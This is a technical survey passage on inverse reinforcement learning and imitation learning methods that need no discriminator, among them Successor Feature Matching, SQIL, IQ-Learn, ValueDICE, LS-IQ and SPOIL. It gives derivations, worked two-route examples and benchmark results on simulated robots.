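A discriminator can overfit or lag behind the policy because it is a network that has to learn the reward player's best move during training. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, a formula gives that move. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer et al., 2024) uses this formula in an algorithm that searches only over policies. The algorithm, Successor Feature Matching (SFM), can also learn from demonstrations that contain states but no actions.

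### Successor features

Let $\phi(s)$ be a vector of features of a state. The successor features of a policy are the discounted feature totals to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\phi(s_{t+k})\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Bigr].$$

*Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) describes successor features, $\psi^\pi$, as a value function with several dimensions, in which features replace rewards. If one feature is 1 when a car is in its lane and 0 otherwise, the matching component of $\psi^\pi$ is the discounted number of future steps in the lane. For a reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, the Q-function is $w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$, so a single $\psi^\pi$ evaluates the policy under every reward that is linear in the features. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation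 Models* (2025) describes behaviour foundation models, which also learn a family of policies for all such rewards in advance.

Successor features obey the same recursion as other value functions, $\psi^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\psi^\pi(s',a')]$, so temporal-difference learning can fit a network to them. For each stored transition from $s$ to $s'$, the learner samples $a'$ from its current policy and moves the prediction at $(s,a)$ towards $\phi(s)+\gamma\psi(s',a')$. Averaging $\psi^\pi$ over starting states and first actions gives the policy's feature totals $\rho(\pi)$.

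### The worst-case reward and one improving step

For rewards $w\cdot\phi$ with weights of length at most 1, the worst-case gap is the length of $\rho_E-\rho(\pi)$, as in the closed-form construction described earlier. The weights that attain it are

$$w^*=\frac{\rho_E-\rho(\pi)}{\lVert\rho_E-\rho(\pi)\rVert_2}.$$

In the two-route example, suppose the learner takes route A on 80 per cent of trips. The learner's feature totals are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and the expert's are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Subtracting the learner's totals from the expert's gives $(-0.3, 0.3)$, so the worst-case weights are about $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and the gap is about 0.42.

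SFM uses the difference itself as the weight vector, which has the same direction but shrinks as the totals approach each other. A learner that takes route A with probability $p$ then has a return of $-0.3p+0.3(1-p)=0.3-0.6p$. With a step size of 0.25, one gradient step lowers $p$ by 0.15, from 0.8 to 0.65. The difference becomes $(-0.15, 0.15)$ and the gap falls to 0.21. Each further step at the same step size halves the gap again.

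As with GAIL's reward, the step has to be small, because a full reinforcement learning run would make the learner take route B on every trip and raise the gap to 0.71.

### The algorithm

Training repeats six steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its transitions to a replay buffer.
2. Recompute the expert's totals $\rho_E$ by summing discounted features along the demonstrations, and smooth the result with a moving average.
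3. Take a temporal-difference step on the successor features.
4. Estimate $\rho(\pi)$ and set $\hat w=\rho_E-\rho(\pi)$.
5. Take a policy step that raises $\hat w\cdot\psi(s,a)$.
6. Take a gradient step on the features $\phi$.

The estimate in step 4 is less simple than it looks. Summing features along fresh rollouts gives a very noisy estimate when $\gamma$ is near 1. Jain and colleagues instead use stored transitions, including those from older policies. Write $f(s)$ for the average of $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ over the current policy's actions. Along any trajectory, whichever policy produced it,

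$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[f(s_t)-\gamma f(s_{t+1})\bigr]=f(s_0),$$

because all the later terms cancel. Therefore

$$\rho(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(s)-\gamma f(s')\bigr]$$

if the learner samples transitions with probabilities that decline as $\gamma^t$ along each trajectory.

The proof depends on that weighting, but the published pseudocode omits it. Under uniform sampling, with $\gamma=0.99$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, the formula gives the average of $f$ over all visited states plus about a tenth of the difference between its first and last values. The learner would then compare the expert's totals from the start of an episode with its own totals from a typical point in an episode. The two are close for a robot that quickly settles into a steady gait, but they can differ a lot when the first actions matter.

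Step 5 needs no separate network for the Q-function, because $\hat w\cdot\psi$ already is the Q-function for the current reward. For a stochastic policy with parameters $\mu$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{buffer},\,a\sim\pi_\mu}\bigl[\nabla_\mu\log\pi_\mu(a\mid s)\ \hat w\cdot\psi(s,a)\bigr].$$

When GAIL's reward changes, its value network has to learn the new values from data. SFM has a practical advantage here because a new $\hat w$ changes every Q-value at once, although $\psi$ still has to be updated as the policy and features change. Steps 4 and 5 use separate samples because multiplying two estimates from the same sample would bias the gradient.

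SFM learns its features, so the engineer does not have to specify them. It trains a network $\phi$ with 128 outputs alongside the policy, by default on a forward dynamics task, which is to predict the next state from $\phi(s)$ and the action. Training $\phi$ uses only the learner's own transitions.

The algorithm can also choose a checkpoint without the true reward. It keeps the policy whose rollouts have feature totals with the smallest squared distance from those of the demonstrations.

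### Ten tasks and one demonstration

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control suite: two with a cheetah, four with a two-legged walker and four with a quadruped. For each task, they trained an expert and gave the learners one of its trajectories. Each learner ran for a million environment steps, with ten random seeds. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so no method could benefit from a bias towards long or short episodes.

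Two baselines received the expert's actions: behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, which learns a single value function. The other three were adversarial and received only states. GAIfO's discriminator evaluates pairs of consecutive states, while the version of moment matching in these tests evaluates single states. OPOLO adds an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. SFM, GAIfO and moment matching used the reinforcement learning algorithm TD7 in the main test and its weaker predecessor TD3 in another. The table shows averages of the reported returns.

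| Method | Expert's actions | Cheetah and walker (6 tasks) | Quadruped (4 tasks) | All ten | All ten with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | No | 822 | 793 | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO | No | 750 | 564 | 676 | 562 |
| Moment matching | No | 620 | 630 | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO | No | 812 | 315 | 613 | Not tested |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | 119 | 168 | 139 | Not applicable |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 43 | 240 | 122 | Not tested |

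SFM had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, its mean score was 16 per cent above its competitors'. Most of the advantage came from the quadruped, and OPOLO nearly equalled SFM on the other two bodies. SFM's return was also more consistent across seeds, with a standard deviation below 100 on nine tasks, while GAIfO's was above 100 on nine.

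The weaker optimizer hardly affected SFM. GAIfO's average also held up on the cheetah and walker, at 743, but on the quadruped it fell from 564 to 289. Part of the difference may come from tuning. Jain and colleagues wrote their own version of GAIfO because they knew of no official one. They stabilized its discriminator with a gradient penalty, although Orsini and colleagues had found spectral normalization to be the better regularizer overall.

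The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of optimizer:

| Features | What trains them | Cheetah and walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Predicting the next state | 822 | 793 |
| Adversarial | Separating the learner's states from the expert's | 698 | 781 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructing the state | 752 | 639 |
| Random | Nothing | 519 | 605 |
| Hilbert | Making distances reflect the number of steps between states | 751 | 210 |
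| Inverse dynamics | Predicting the action between two states | 822 | 155 |

With random, Hilbert or inverse dynamics features, SFM's average over all ten tasks was between 534 and 555, well below GAIfO's 676. The main results use the features that scored best on these same tasks under the true reward. An engineer without a reward cannot choose features this way, and cannot compare their feature gaps instead, because the gap is in different units for each set of features.

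### Learning from states only

SFM does not need the expert's actions because $\phi$ depends only on the state. The learner finds out from its own experience which actions lead to the right states. SFM could therefore in principle learn from video and motion-capture recordings, though the experiments used the simulator's full state.

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes two older approaches to imitation from observation. One infers the missing actions, usually with an inverse dynamics model, and the other trains a discriminator on state transitions. Inverse dynamics models appear to cause problems on complicated bodies. OPOLO and SFM with inverse dynamics features both did well on the cheetah and walker but failed on the quadruped, and Jain and colleagues suspect that an inverse dynamics model is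 hard to learn for the quadruped.

Adversarial methods also remain an option when demonstrations are scarce. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) learn a reward and a planner together from one or a few state-only demonstrations, and test the result in simulation and on real-world navigation.

A reward that ignores actions cannot represent an expert's preference for saving motor effort if that effort cannot be inferred from the state. The learner must also interact with the environment, because demonstrations without actions do not show what any action does. An offline method, such as the one in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), depends on the expert's actions. If the demonstrator's body differs from the robot's, the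 robot may be unable to make some of the demonstrated transitions. The SFM experiments did not test this case, because the expert and learner had the same body.

### What remains of the game

Jain and colleagues call SFM non-adversarial, and it has no trained opponent, which removes the discriminator's learning rate, its regularizer and the ratio of its updates to the policy's. But SFM still minimizes the worst-case gap over the reward class, using a formula to solve the inner problem. In game terms, the reward player gives a best response to every policy, as in the primal arrangement. They also write that SFM replaces the two-level optimization with a single reinforcement learning problem. Training does take a single run, but the reward changes whenever the policy does.

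Abbeel and Ng's projection method already used this formula, with a full reinforcement learning run in every round. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) replaced that run with a policy gradient step under the closed-form weights. They describe the procedure as alternating between fitting a local reinforcement learning problem and improving the policy on it. The policy gradient step reduces the worst-case gap for the same reason that GAIL's policy step reduces its divergence. Their trust-region version also recomputes the weights as the policy changes within a step, using feature totals from each visited state and action. Those totals are successor features, estimated from rollouts instead of by temporal differences. SFM adds temporal-difference learning, which allows reuse of old data, and learned features.

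Ho and colleagues claim only that their method converges to local minima, because the gap is not a convex function of a neural network's weights. This may matter little in practice, since on small grids with signed features their policies achieved at least 98 per cent of the performance of a linear program that finds the global optimum. Their highway results were more mixed. Human drivers demonstrating an evasive style averaged 149.5 km/h, while the learner averaged 110.4 km/h.

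Even a perfect match of the feature totals protects the learner only against rewards in the span of the features. Suppose the expert takes route A in the morning and route B in the evening to avoid traffic. A learner that does the reverse has the same shares of time on each route and a measured gap of zero, yet it sits in traffic twice a day. In general, if the true reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)+e(s)$, with $w$ of length at most 1 and the remainder $e$ never larger than $\bar e$ in size, then

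$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\ \le\ \lVert\rho_E-\rho(\pi)\rVert_2+2H\bar e,$$

where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, but with $H=100$ a remainder of 0.05 per step can cost 10 units of return.

Learned features make it harder to check the assumption that the expert's reward lies in their span. Jain and colleagues conjecture that features able to distinguish many behaviours will satisfy it, which they support with experiments but do not prove. The reward class also changes during training because the features do. Training the features adversarially would target whatever separates expert from learner, but it reintroduces an opponent, and in the ablation it again required a gradient penalty and a decaying learning rate.

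Solving for the reward in closed form doesn't make exploration easier. In the tree-shaped problem, the formula gives the right weights, but the learner still has to find the expert's branch by acting. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining SFM with resets to the expert's states.

### Other rewards that need no discriminator

Three other methods construct the reward without training a network to tell the expert from the learner. The table shows each method applied to the two routes, with five expert trips on each route and a learner that has taken route A on eight of ten trips. SFM's weights are shown before they are scaled to unit length.

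| Method | Reward on route A | Reward on route B | What the engineer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | −0.3 | 0.3 | How to train the features |
| AdRIL, exact-match kernel | −0.3 | 0.3 | A kernel and how often to update the reward |
| SQIL | 0.38 on average | 0.71 on average | When to stop |
| Primal Wasserstein | High for five trips, then low | High | A distance between state-action pairs |

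AdRIL, by Swamy and colleagues, uses a kernel $K(x,y)$, a function that measures the similarity of two state-action pairs. The reward of a pair is its average similarity to the expert's data minus its average similarity to the learner's data from all rounds so far. SFM's reward has the same form, with $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ as the kernel and without the average over rounds. A Gaussian kernel can represent far more reward functions than a short list of features can, but the engineer has to decide what counts as similar.

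AdRIL did better than GAIL on two simulated robots but required careful tuning of the number of steps between reward updates. Swamy and colleagues tried six values from 1,250 to 50,000 and kept the smallest. They recommend choosing the value by evaluating trained policies. Drawing half of each batch from the expert's data helped on one robot, but they warn that this can badly hurt learning on other tasks.

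*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses constant rewards. The learner stores the demonstrations with a reward of 1 and its own transitions with a reward of 0, and trains a soft Q-function on equal numbers of each. Q-learning passes the value of the demonstrated states back to states that lead to them, so when the learner has drifted away, actions that lead back have higher values. Turning any existing off-policy algorithm into SQIL requires changing only a few lines of code. Reddy and colleagues also show that SQIL closely resembles behaviour cloning with a penalty on the size of the rewards that the Q-function implies.

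Although the labels never change, their average does. If a state-action pair has density $d_E$ in the demonstrations and $d_B$ in the learner's buffer, its average reward is

$$\frac{d_E}{d_E+d_B},$$

which is the output of GAIL's best discriminator for the same data. SQIL therefore obtains a discriminator's signal without a discriminator, but it gives up control over how that signal changes as the buffer fills. The average reward for expert behaviour declines towards one half as the learner improves. Reddy and colleagues stop training when the error of the Q-function reaches its minimum, and they report no harm from the decline. Swamy and colleagues object that SQIL has no guarantee on the quality of its solution, and in their tests its performance collapsed.

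In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) minimize the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total distance the learner's state-action pairs would have to move to match the expert's. The best matching between the two sets of pairs depends on the whole episode, so they use a greedy one. At each step, they match the learner's new pair to the nearest unmatched expert pair, and the reward falls exponentially with the distance between them. If the expert visited positions 0 and 2 and the learner visits 1.1 and then 3, the greedy matching assigns 1.1 to 2 and 3 to 0, for a total distance of 3.9. The best matching has a total of 2.1. Because the greedy total is never smaller than the best total, the learner minimizes an upper bound on the true distance.

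The reward also depends on history. In the two-route example, the first five trips on route A match the expert's exactly, but the next three have to be matched to the expert's trips on route B. A policy given only the current state cannot distinguish these cases. The method also requires choosing a distance. Dadashi and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, which suits joint angles and speeds but not images. For a door-opening task with video demonstrations and no actions, they had to learn the distance first. That experiment also weakens Jain and colleagues' claim that SFM is the first non-adversarial method to learn interactively from states alone.

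The method taught a simulated humanoid to run from one subsampled demonstration, with a return above 7,000. A return of 5,000 corresponds to standing. The method's reward is always positive, which encourages the learner to stay upright but cannot explain why it runs. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial method, did poorly on this task even after an extensive search over its settings. It learned in fewer environment steps on three of the other five tasks, although Dadashi and colleagues point out that tuning it also uses environment steps.

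## Replacing reward and policy by one value function

Successor Feature Matching and related methods still search for a policy under a reward that changes as the policy changes. The change of variables replaces the policy and reward with a single Q-function, so the learner can search over only Q-functions. *RIZE* (2025), a recent method of this kind, credits Piot and colleagues (2014) with the idea of expressing rewards through Q-functions.

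### The inverse Bellman operator

Start from the penalized game that led to GAIL, with the entropy weight set to 1 and the reward player moving first,

$$\max_f\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}[f]-\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}[f]-\mathcal H(\pi)-\psi(f),$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$. For any function $Q$ and policy $\pi$, define

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr],\qquad (\mathcal T^\pi Q)(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\bigl[V^\pi(s')\bigr].$$

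The inverse soft Bellman operator $\mathcal T^\pi$ recovers the reward from $Q$ by subtracting the future value that the usual Bellman operator adds. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) prove in *IQ-Learn* that for a fixed policy each reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$. Finding $Q$ from the reward means solving a linear system, which has a unique solution because $\gamma<1$. Replacing $f$ with $\mathcal T^\pi Q$ therefore leaves the set of possible rewards unchanged.

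The substitution also removes the learner's occupancy measure. The learner's expected reward plus its entropy is

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\bigl[V^\pi(s)-\gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr] =(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\bigl[V^\pi(s_0)\bigr],$$

because the values of later states cancel along each trajectory, as in SFM's estimate of feature totals. The starting states do not depend on the policy, so the learner can estimate this quantity without running it.

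For a fixed $Q$, the policy player's best response is the soft-optimal policy $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. With a penalty of $c$ times the squared reward on expert data, the game becomes

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\bigl[r_Q-c\,r_Q^2\bigr]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(s_0)\bigr],\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(s')\bigr].$$

Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, with $Q=(5,4)$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Then $V=\log(e^5+e^4)\approx5.31$, and the policy takes the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The rewards are $5-0.9\times5.31\approx0.22$ and $4-0.9\times5.31\approx-0.78$. The policy's average reward of $-0.05$ plus its entropy of 0.58 is 0.53, which equals $(1-0.9)\times5.31$, as expected from the cancellation.

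Adding 10 to both Q-values would leave the probabilities unchanged and raise both rewards by 1. The original and shifted Q-functions therefore fit any demonstrations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which favours the smaller rewards.

Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$ when the term inside the first expectation increases with the reward. With the squared penalty, the term increases only for rewards below $1/(2c)$, a range that contains the optimal rewards. When $Q$ is a neural network, the objective is not concave in the network's weights, so training can still stop at a poor solution.

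### ValueDICE

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, had already used the cancellation in their algorithm ValueDICE. They minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence from learner to expert, which also underlies AIRL's log-ratio reward, in the form

$$-\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_E})=\min_x\ \log\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\bigl[e^{x(s,a)}\bigr]-\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\bigl[x(s,a)\bigr].$$

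The best $x$ is $\log(d^\pi/d^{\pi_E})$, up to a constant. They then set $x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]$, where $a'$ comes from the learner's policy, and the second expectation reduces to starting states:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \log\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\Bigl[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]}\Bigr]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\bigl[\nu(s_0,a_0)\bigr].$$

Training needs only expert transitions and starting states. The function $\nu$ is a Q-function for the cost $x$, and the policy moves towards actions with low $\nu$. Using $\nu$ removes the separate reward, but training is still adversarial because the policy and $\nu$ optimize the same objective in opposite directions.

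When the learner can also interact with the environment, Kostrikov and colleagues mix its stored transitions into both distributions with a weight of 10 per cent, which leaves the expert's policy optimal. With one demonstration, ValueDICE matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic on every simulated robot tested except a two-legged walker. With ten, it learned faster than the other methods, but behaviour cloning also reached the expert's level. They also reported that ValueDICE beat behaviour cloning from one demonstration without any interaction, but other researchers later disputed this result.

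### IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues' algorithm, IQ-Learn, also removes the policy player. With discrete actions, it trains a single Q-network and computes the policy from it with a formula. With continuous actions, the sum inside $V$ becomes an integral too hard to compute, so a second network approximates $\pi_Q$ using soft actor-critic's ordinary policy update. For a fixed $Q$, this update always moves the policy towards the soft-optimal one, whereas ValueDICE's opposing gradient steps can move it away. Converting an existing soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic program to IQ-Learn takes fewer than 15 lines of code.

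The cancellation holds for the occupancy measure of any policy. IQ-Learn can therefore estimate $(1-\gamma)\mathbb E[V(s_0)]$ by averaging $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over whatever transitions are available. The online version draws half of them from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own runs. The offline version uses only the demonstrations, and its objective simplifies to

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\bigl[Q(s,a)-V(s)\bigr]-c\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\bigl[r_Q(s,a)^2\bigr].$$

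Since $Q(s,a)-V(s)=\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, the first term is behaviour cloning's log-likelihood. Only the penalty uses the dynamics, by linking the Q-values of successive states. Setting $\gamma=0$ breaks this link. When Garg and colleagues did this on a pole-balancing task with one demonstration, training became unstable and the policy's return decayed.

They report these returns on simulated robots after training online from one demonstration:

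| Robot | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came close to the expert's score on most of the six Atari games tested, but on BeamRider it scored 3,025 against the expert's 4,295.

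These results did not hold on every benchmark. In Jain and colleagues' ten-task comparison, IQ-Learn had the lowest average return of all the methods. Tasks and settings differed between the two studies, so the cause of the low return is unclear.

Garg and colleagues also use a three-state loop to show why the dynamics matter. The expert's single demonstration never visits the third state, but the learner lands there half the time. Behaviour cloning scored 54 out of 100 because it had no data on how to get back, while IQ-Learn and SQIL scored 100. Both of these interacted with the environment, however, so the example shows the value of interaction more than the value of the change of variables.

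### LS-IQ and bounded rewards

With the penalty on expert data alone, the best reward is $\frac{1}{2c}(1-d^\pi/d^{\pi_E})$, which has no lower limit. If the learner's density at some pair is 0.3, the expert's is 0.001 and $c=1$, the reward is about $-150$. In practice Garg and colleagues penalized rewards on the learner's data as well, and Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what that does. With equal weight on both sources, the best reward is

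$$\frac1c\cdot\frac{d^{\pi_E}-d^\pi}{d^{\pi_E}+d^\pi},$$

which lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the same example it is $-0.99$. The learner then minimizes a bounded divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and its own.

Completing the square turns the objective, apart from the entropy term, into a regression. For $c=1$, the learner fits $r_Q$ to $+1$ on expert transitions and to $-1$ on its own, much like SQIL with its labels of 1 and 0. This view exposed an error in IQ-Learn, which assigns a value of zero to the end of an episode. If each of the learner's own steps is worth $-1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, ending early should have the same value as staying in a bad state forever, which is $-100$. A value of zero gives the learner an incentive to end episodes early by failing, the same bias that the reward $\log D$ has. On a small navigation task where entering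 a red zone ended the episode, IQ-Learn did not reach the goal reliably, while the corrected version did.

Penalizing the learner's data makes the penalty depend on the policy, so $\pi_Q$ is no longer the exact best response. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained an additional critic to correct this, but it had little effect. They also replaced the usual target for expert actions, which depends on the network's own estimate of the next state's value, with the constant $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. This change biases the objective and has only an intuitive justification, but it improved performance significantly.

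On six simulated walking and running tasks, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn with 1 to 25 demonstrations. LS-IQ needs the learner's transitions. Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned the penalty and entropy weights separately for each task.

### SPOIL and a guarantee without a model of the expert

SPOIL, an offline algorithm by Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, dispenses with rewards and works with Q-functions alone. Like AdVIL, it uses the expansion of the imitation gap over expert states, which in the discounted setting is $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ times

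$$L(\pi,Q)=\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_E}}\Bigl[Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}Q(s,a')\Bigr]$$

at $Q=Q^\pi$. Both methods minimize the largest value of $L$ over a class of Q-functions. IQ-Learn has the same objective once the entropy and the penalty are gone.

Moulin and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's reliance on those two terms to the order of optimization. IQ-Learn solves for the policy first and then searches over $Q$. Without entropy, a tiny change in $Q$ can switch the best policy from one action to another, so the function it searches is far from smooth. SPOIL solves for $Q$ first. In each round $k$, it finds the $Q_k$ that maximizes $L$ on the demonstrations, then updates the policy gradually:

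$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}.$$

After the last round, the algorithm returns one of the policies at random. The game is between a policy and a Q-function, with no reward player, and resembles the primal arrangement of inverse reinforcement learning.

The guarantee assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features. SPOIL then needs on the order of $dH^4/\varepsilon^2$ expert samples, up to logarithmic factors, for an expected gap of $\varepsilon$, however complicated the expert's policy is. For $d=7$, $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=5$, that is 28 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

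For a general class of Q-functions, the amount of data required grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The policy after $K$ rounds depends on the sum of $K$ Q-functions. In the linear case, $d$ numbers still describe this sum, but in general it grows more complex with every round, so more rounds require more data.

SPOIL replaces an assumption about the expert with one about the environment, namely that the function class contains the Q-function of every policy the algorithm might produce. Using a larger network does not by itself guarantee this. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that important offline value-based methods can fail even with infinite data if the class is only known to contain the expert's Q-function.

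Moulin and colleagues built a random problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. They used two experts, a seven-parameter policy and a three-layer network trained to copy it. SPOIL imitated both well. Behaviour cloning did much worse on the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. Behaviour cloning would probably have done better with a seven-parameter policy class, since the network was a copy of such a policy, but an engineer would not know this in advance. Moulin and colleagues expect behaviour cloning to win when the environment is more complex than the expert.

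On three standard control tasks, SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behaviour cloning. The proof requires exact maximization over $Q$, but these experiments used a single gradient step instead.

### Reading Q off a diffusion policy

Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning, the offline method by Chen and colleagues, does not train a policy against a reward. It starts from a diffusion policy, a generative model that turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. To make these corrections, the model learns the gradient of $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action. If the expert is soft-optimal, then $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Because $V$ does not depend on the action, this gradient is also the gradient of $Q$.

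The method recovers the reward in three stages, and each uses the finished output of the one before:

1. Fit a Q-network whose gradient matches the diffusion model's and which ranks expert actions slightly above nearby ones. Then fit a value network $V$ to it by regression.
2. Estimate an offset $b(s)$ for each state. Gradients with respect to the action cannot reveal such an offset, just as the policy did not change when both Q-values in the two-action example rose by 10. The method picks offsets that keep the implied rewards small along observed transitions and give states that end an episode a value of zero. It then refits $V$.
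3. Train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

The offline data must include both demonstrations and trajectories from a simple reference policy, so someone has to run that policy in the environment beforehand.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a pen-turning robotic hand and a block-pushing task called Push-T. They report that it was two to three times as fast as the fastest competitor. Their running times, which include training the diffusion model, give speed-ups ranging from 1.7 times on the largest maze to 3.2 times on the smallest. In the kitchen, the method took 1.87 hours, compared with 3.33 for the fastest competitor and 13.72 for IQ-Learn. Averaged over the six tasks, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the best competitor, 0.64 for ValueDICE and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

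The method outputs a reward, so an engineer who wants a policy optimized for it must still run reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used soft actor-critic for this in each maze and kitchen evaluation. Performance also fell when they halved or quartered the number of demonstrations, since the first stage learns $Q$ only around expert actions. The derivation also assumes that the diffusion model's gradient is exact.

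### One sampled next state in place of an average

The reward $r_Q$ contains an average over next states, but a recorded transition shows only one of them. Using that single state in place of the average keeps the estimate unbiased where the reward enters linearly, but biases it where the reward is squared or exponentiated. Suppose $Q(s,a)=1$, the next state has value 0 or 2 with equal probability, and there is no discounting. The true reward is $1-1=0$, so its square is 0 and its exponential is 1. Single samples give rewards of 1 and $-1$, whose squares average 1 and whose exponentials average about 1.54. A squared penalty estimated this way also penalizes actions with uncertain outcomes.

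ValueDICE has this bias and a second one, which comes from taking the logarithm of an expectation and makes small-batch estimates biased even when transitions are deterministic. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged both biases and found the simple estimates good enough on their benchmarks. The simulated robots in those benchmarks move almost deterministically, so the tests could hardly have exposed the first bias. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives the bias under random transitions as a reason to derive a different method.

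Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, also object that mixing in stored data changes the original matching problem and that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. According to *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), the assumption is that samples come from a stationary distribution of states and actions. In that paper's tests on the half-cheetah, ValueDICE's success varied with the kind of policy that produced the demonstrations.

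Existing methods fix parts of the problem. Garg and colleagues rewrite the same divergence without the outer logarithm, which removes the small-batch bias but leaves the average over next states inside an exponential. In the squared form, a learner can compute the next state's value with a frozen copy of the network, called a target network. The gradient then passes only through $Q(s,a)$, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient. IQ-Learn on continuous tasks and LS-IQ both use target networks.

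### Missing actions and rewards tied to the dynamics

A discriminator can compare states alone, but these objectives evaluate $Q$ at the expert's action. When the demonstrations lack actions, IQ-Learn substitutes actions from its own policy. Its return on the hopper then fell to 2,507 with one demonstration, but recovered to 3,465 with ten. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that this substitution performed poorly on their harder tasks. They instead inferred the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model trained on the learner's transitions, and LS-IQ then did about as well as it had with the expert's real actions. Jain and colleagues had trouble with inverse dynamics on a quadruped, which suggests that whether this method works depends on the robot's body.

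Extracting a reward from $Q$ with the formula $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$ requires next states, either from the environment or from a model of it. Chen and colleagues fit a reward network in a final regression that averages over recorded transitions, so the finished network needs only a state and an action.

The recovered reward also depends on the dynamics of the training environment, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents simple transfer to a different one. They report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on the hopper, but they compare totals over whole episodes. These totals can correlate simply because a robot that falls early collects less under both rewards. Chen and colleagues got their lower figure for IQ-Learn from a stricter test on other tasks, comparing individual state-action pairs.

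### Does offline ValueDICE improve on behaviour cloning?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, argue that ValueDICE's offline success comes from its similarity to behaviour cloning. Its offline objective contains only states from the demonstrations, so it does not guide the policy in other states. They prove that in the tabular setting with $\gamma=0$, the behaviour cloning solution is one of ValueDICE's optima. For a related objective, the total absolute difference between occupancy measures, the behaviour cloning solution is the only optimum when there is one demonstration. They could not prove that ValueDICE reduces to behaviour cloning when $\gamma>0$, as it is in practice.

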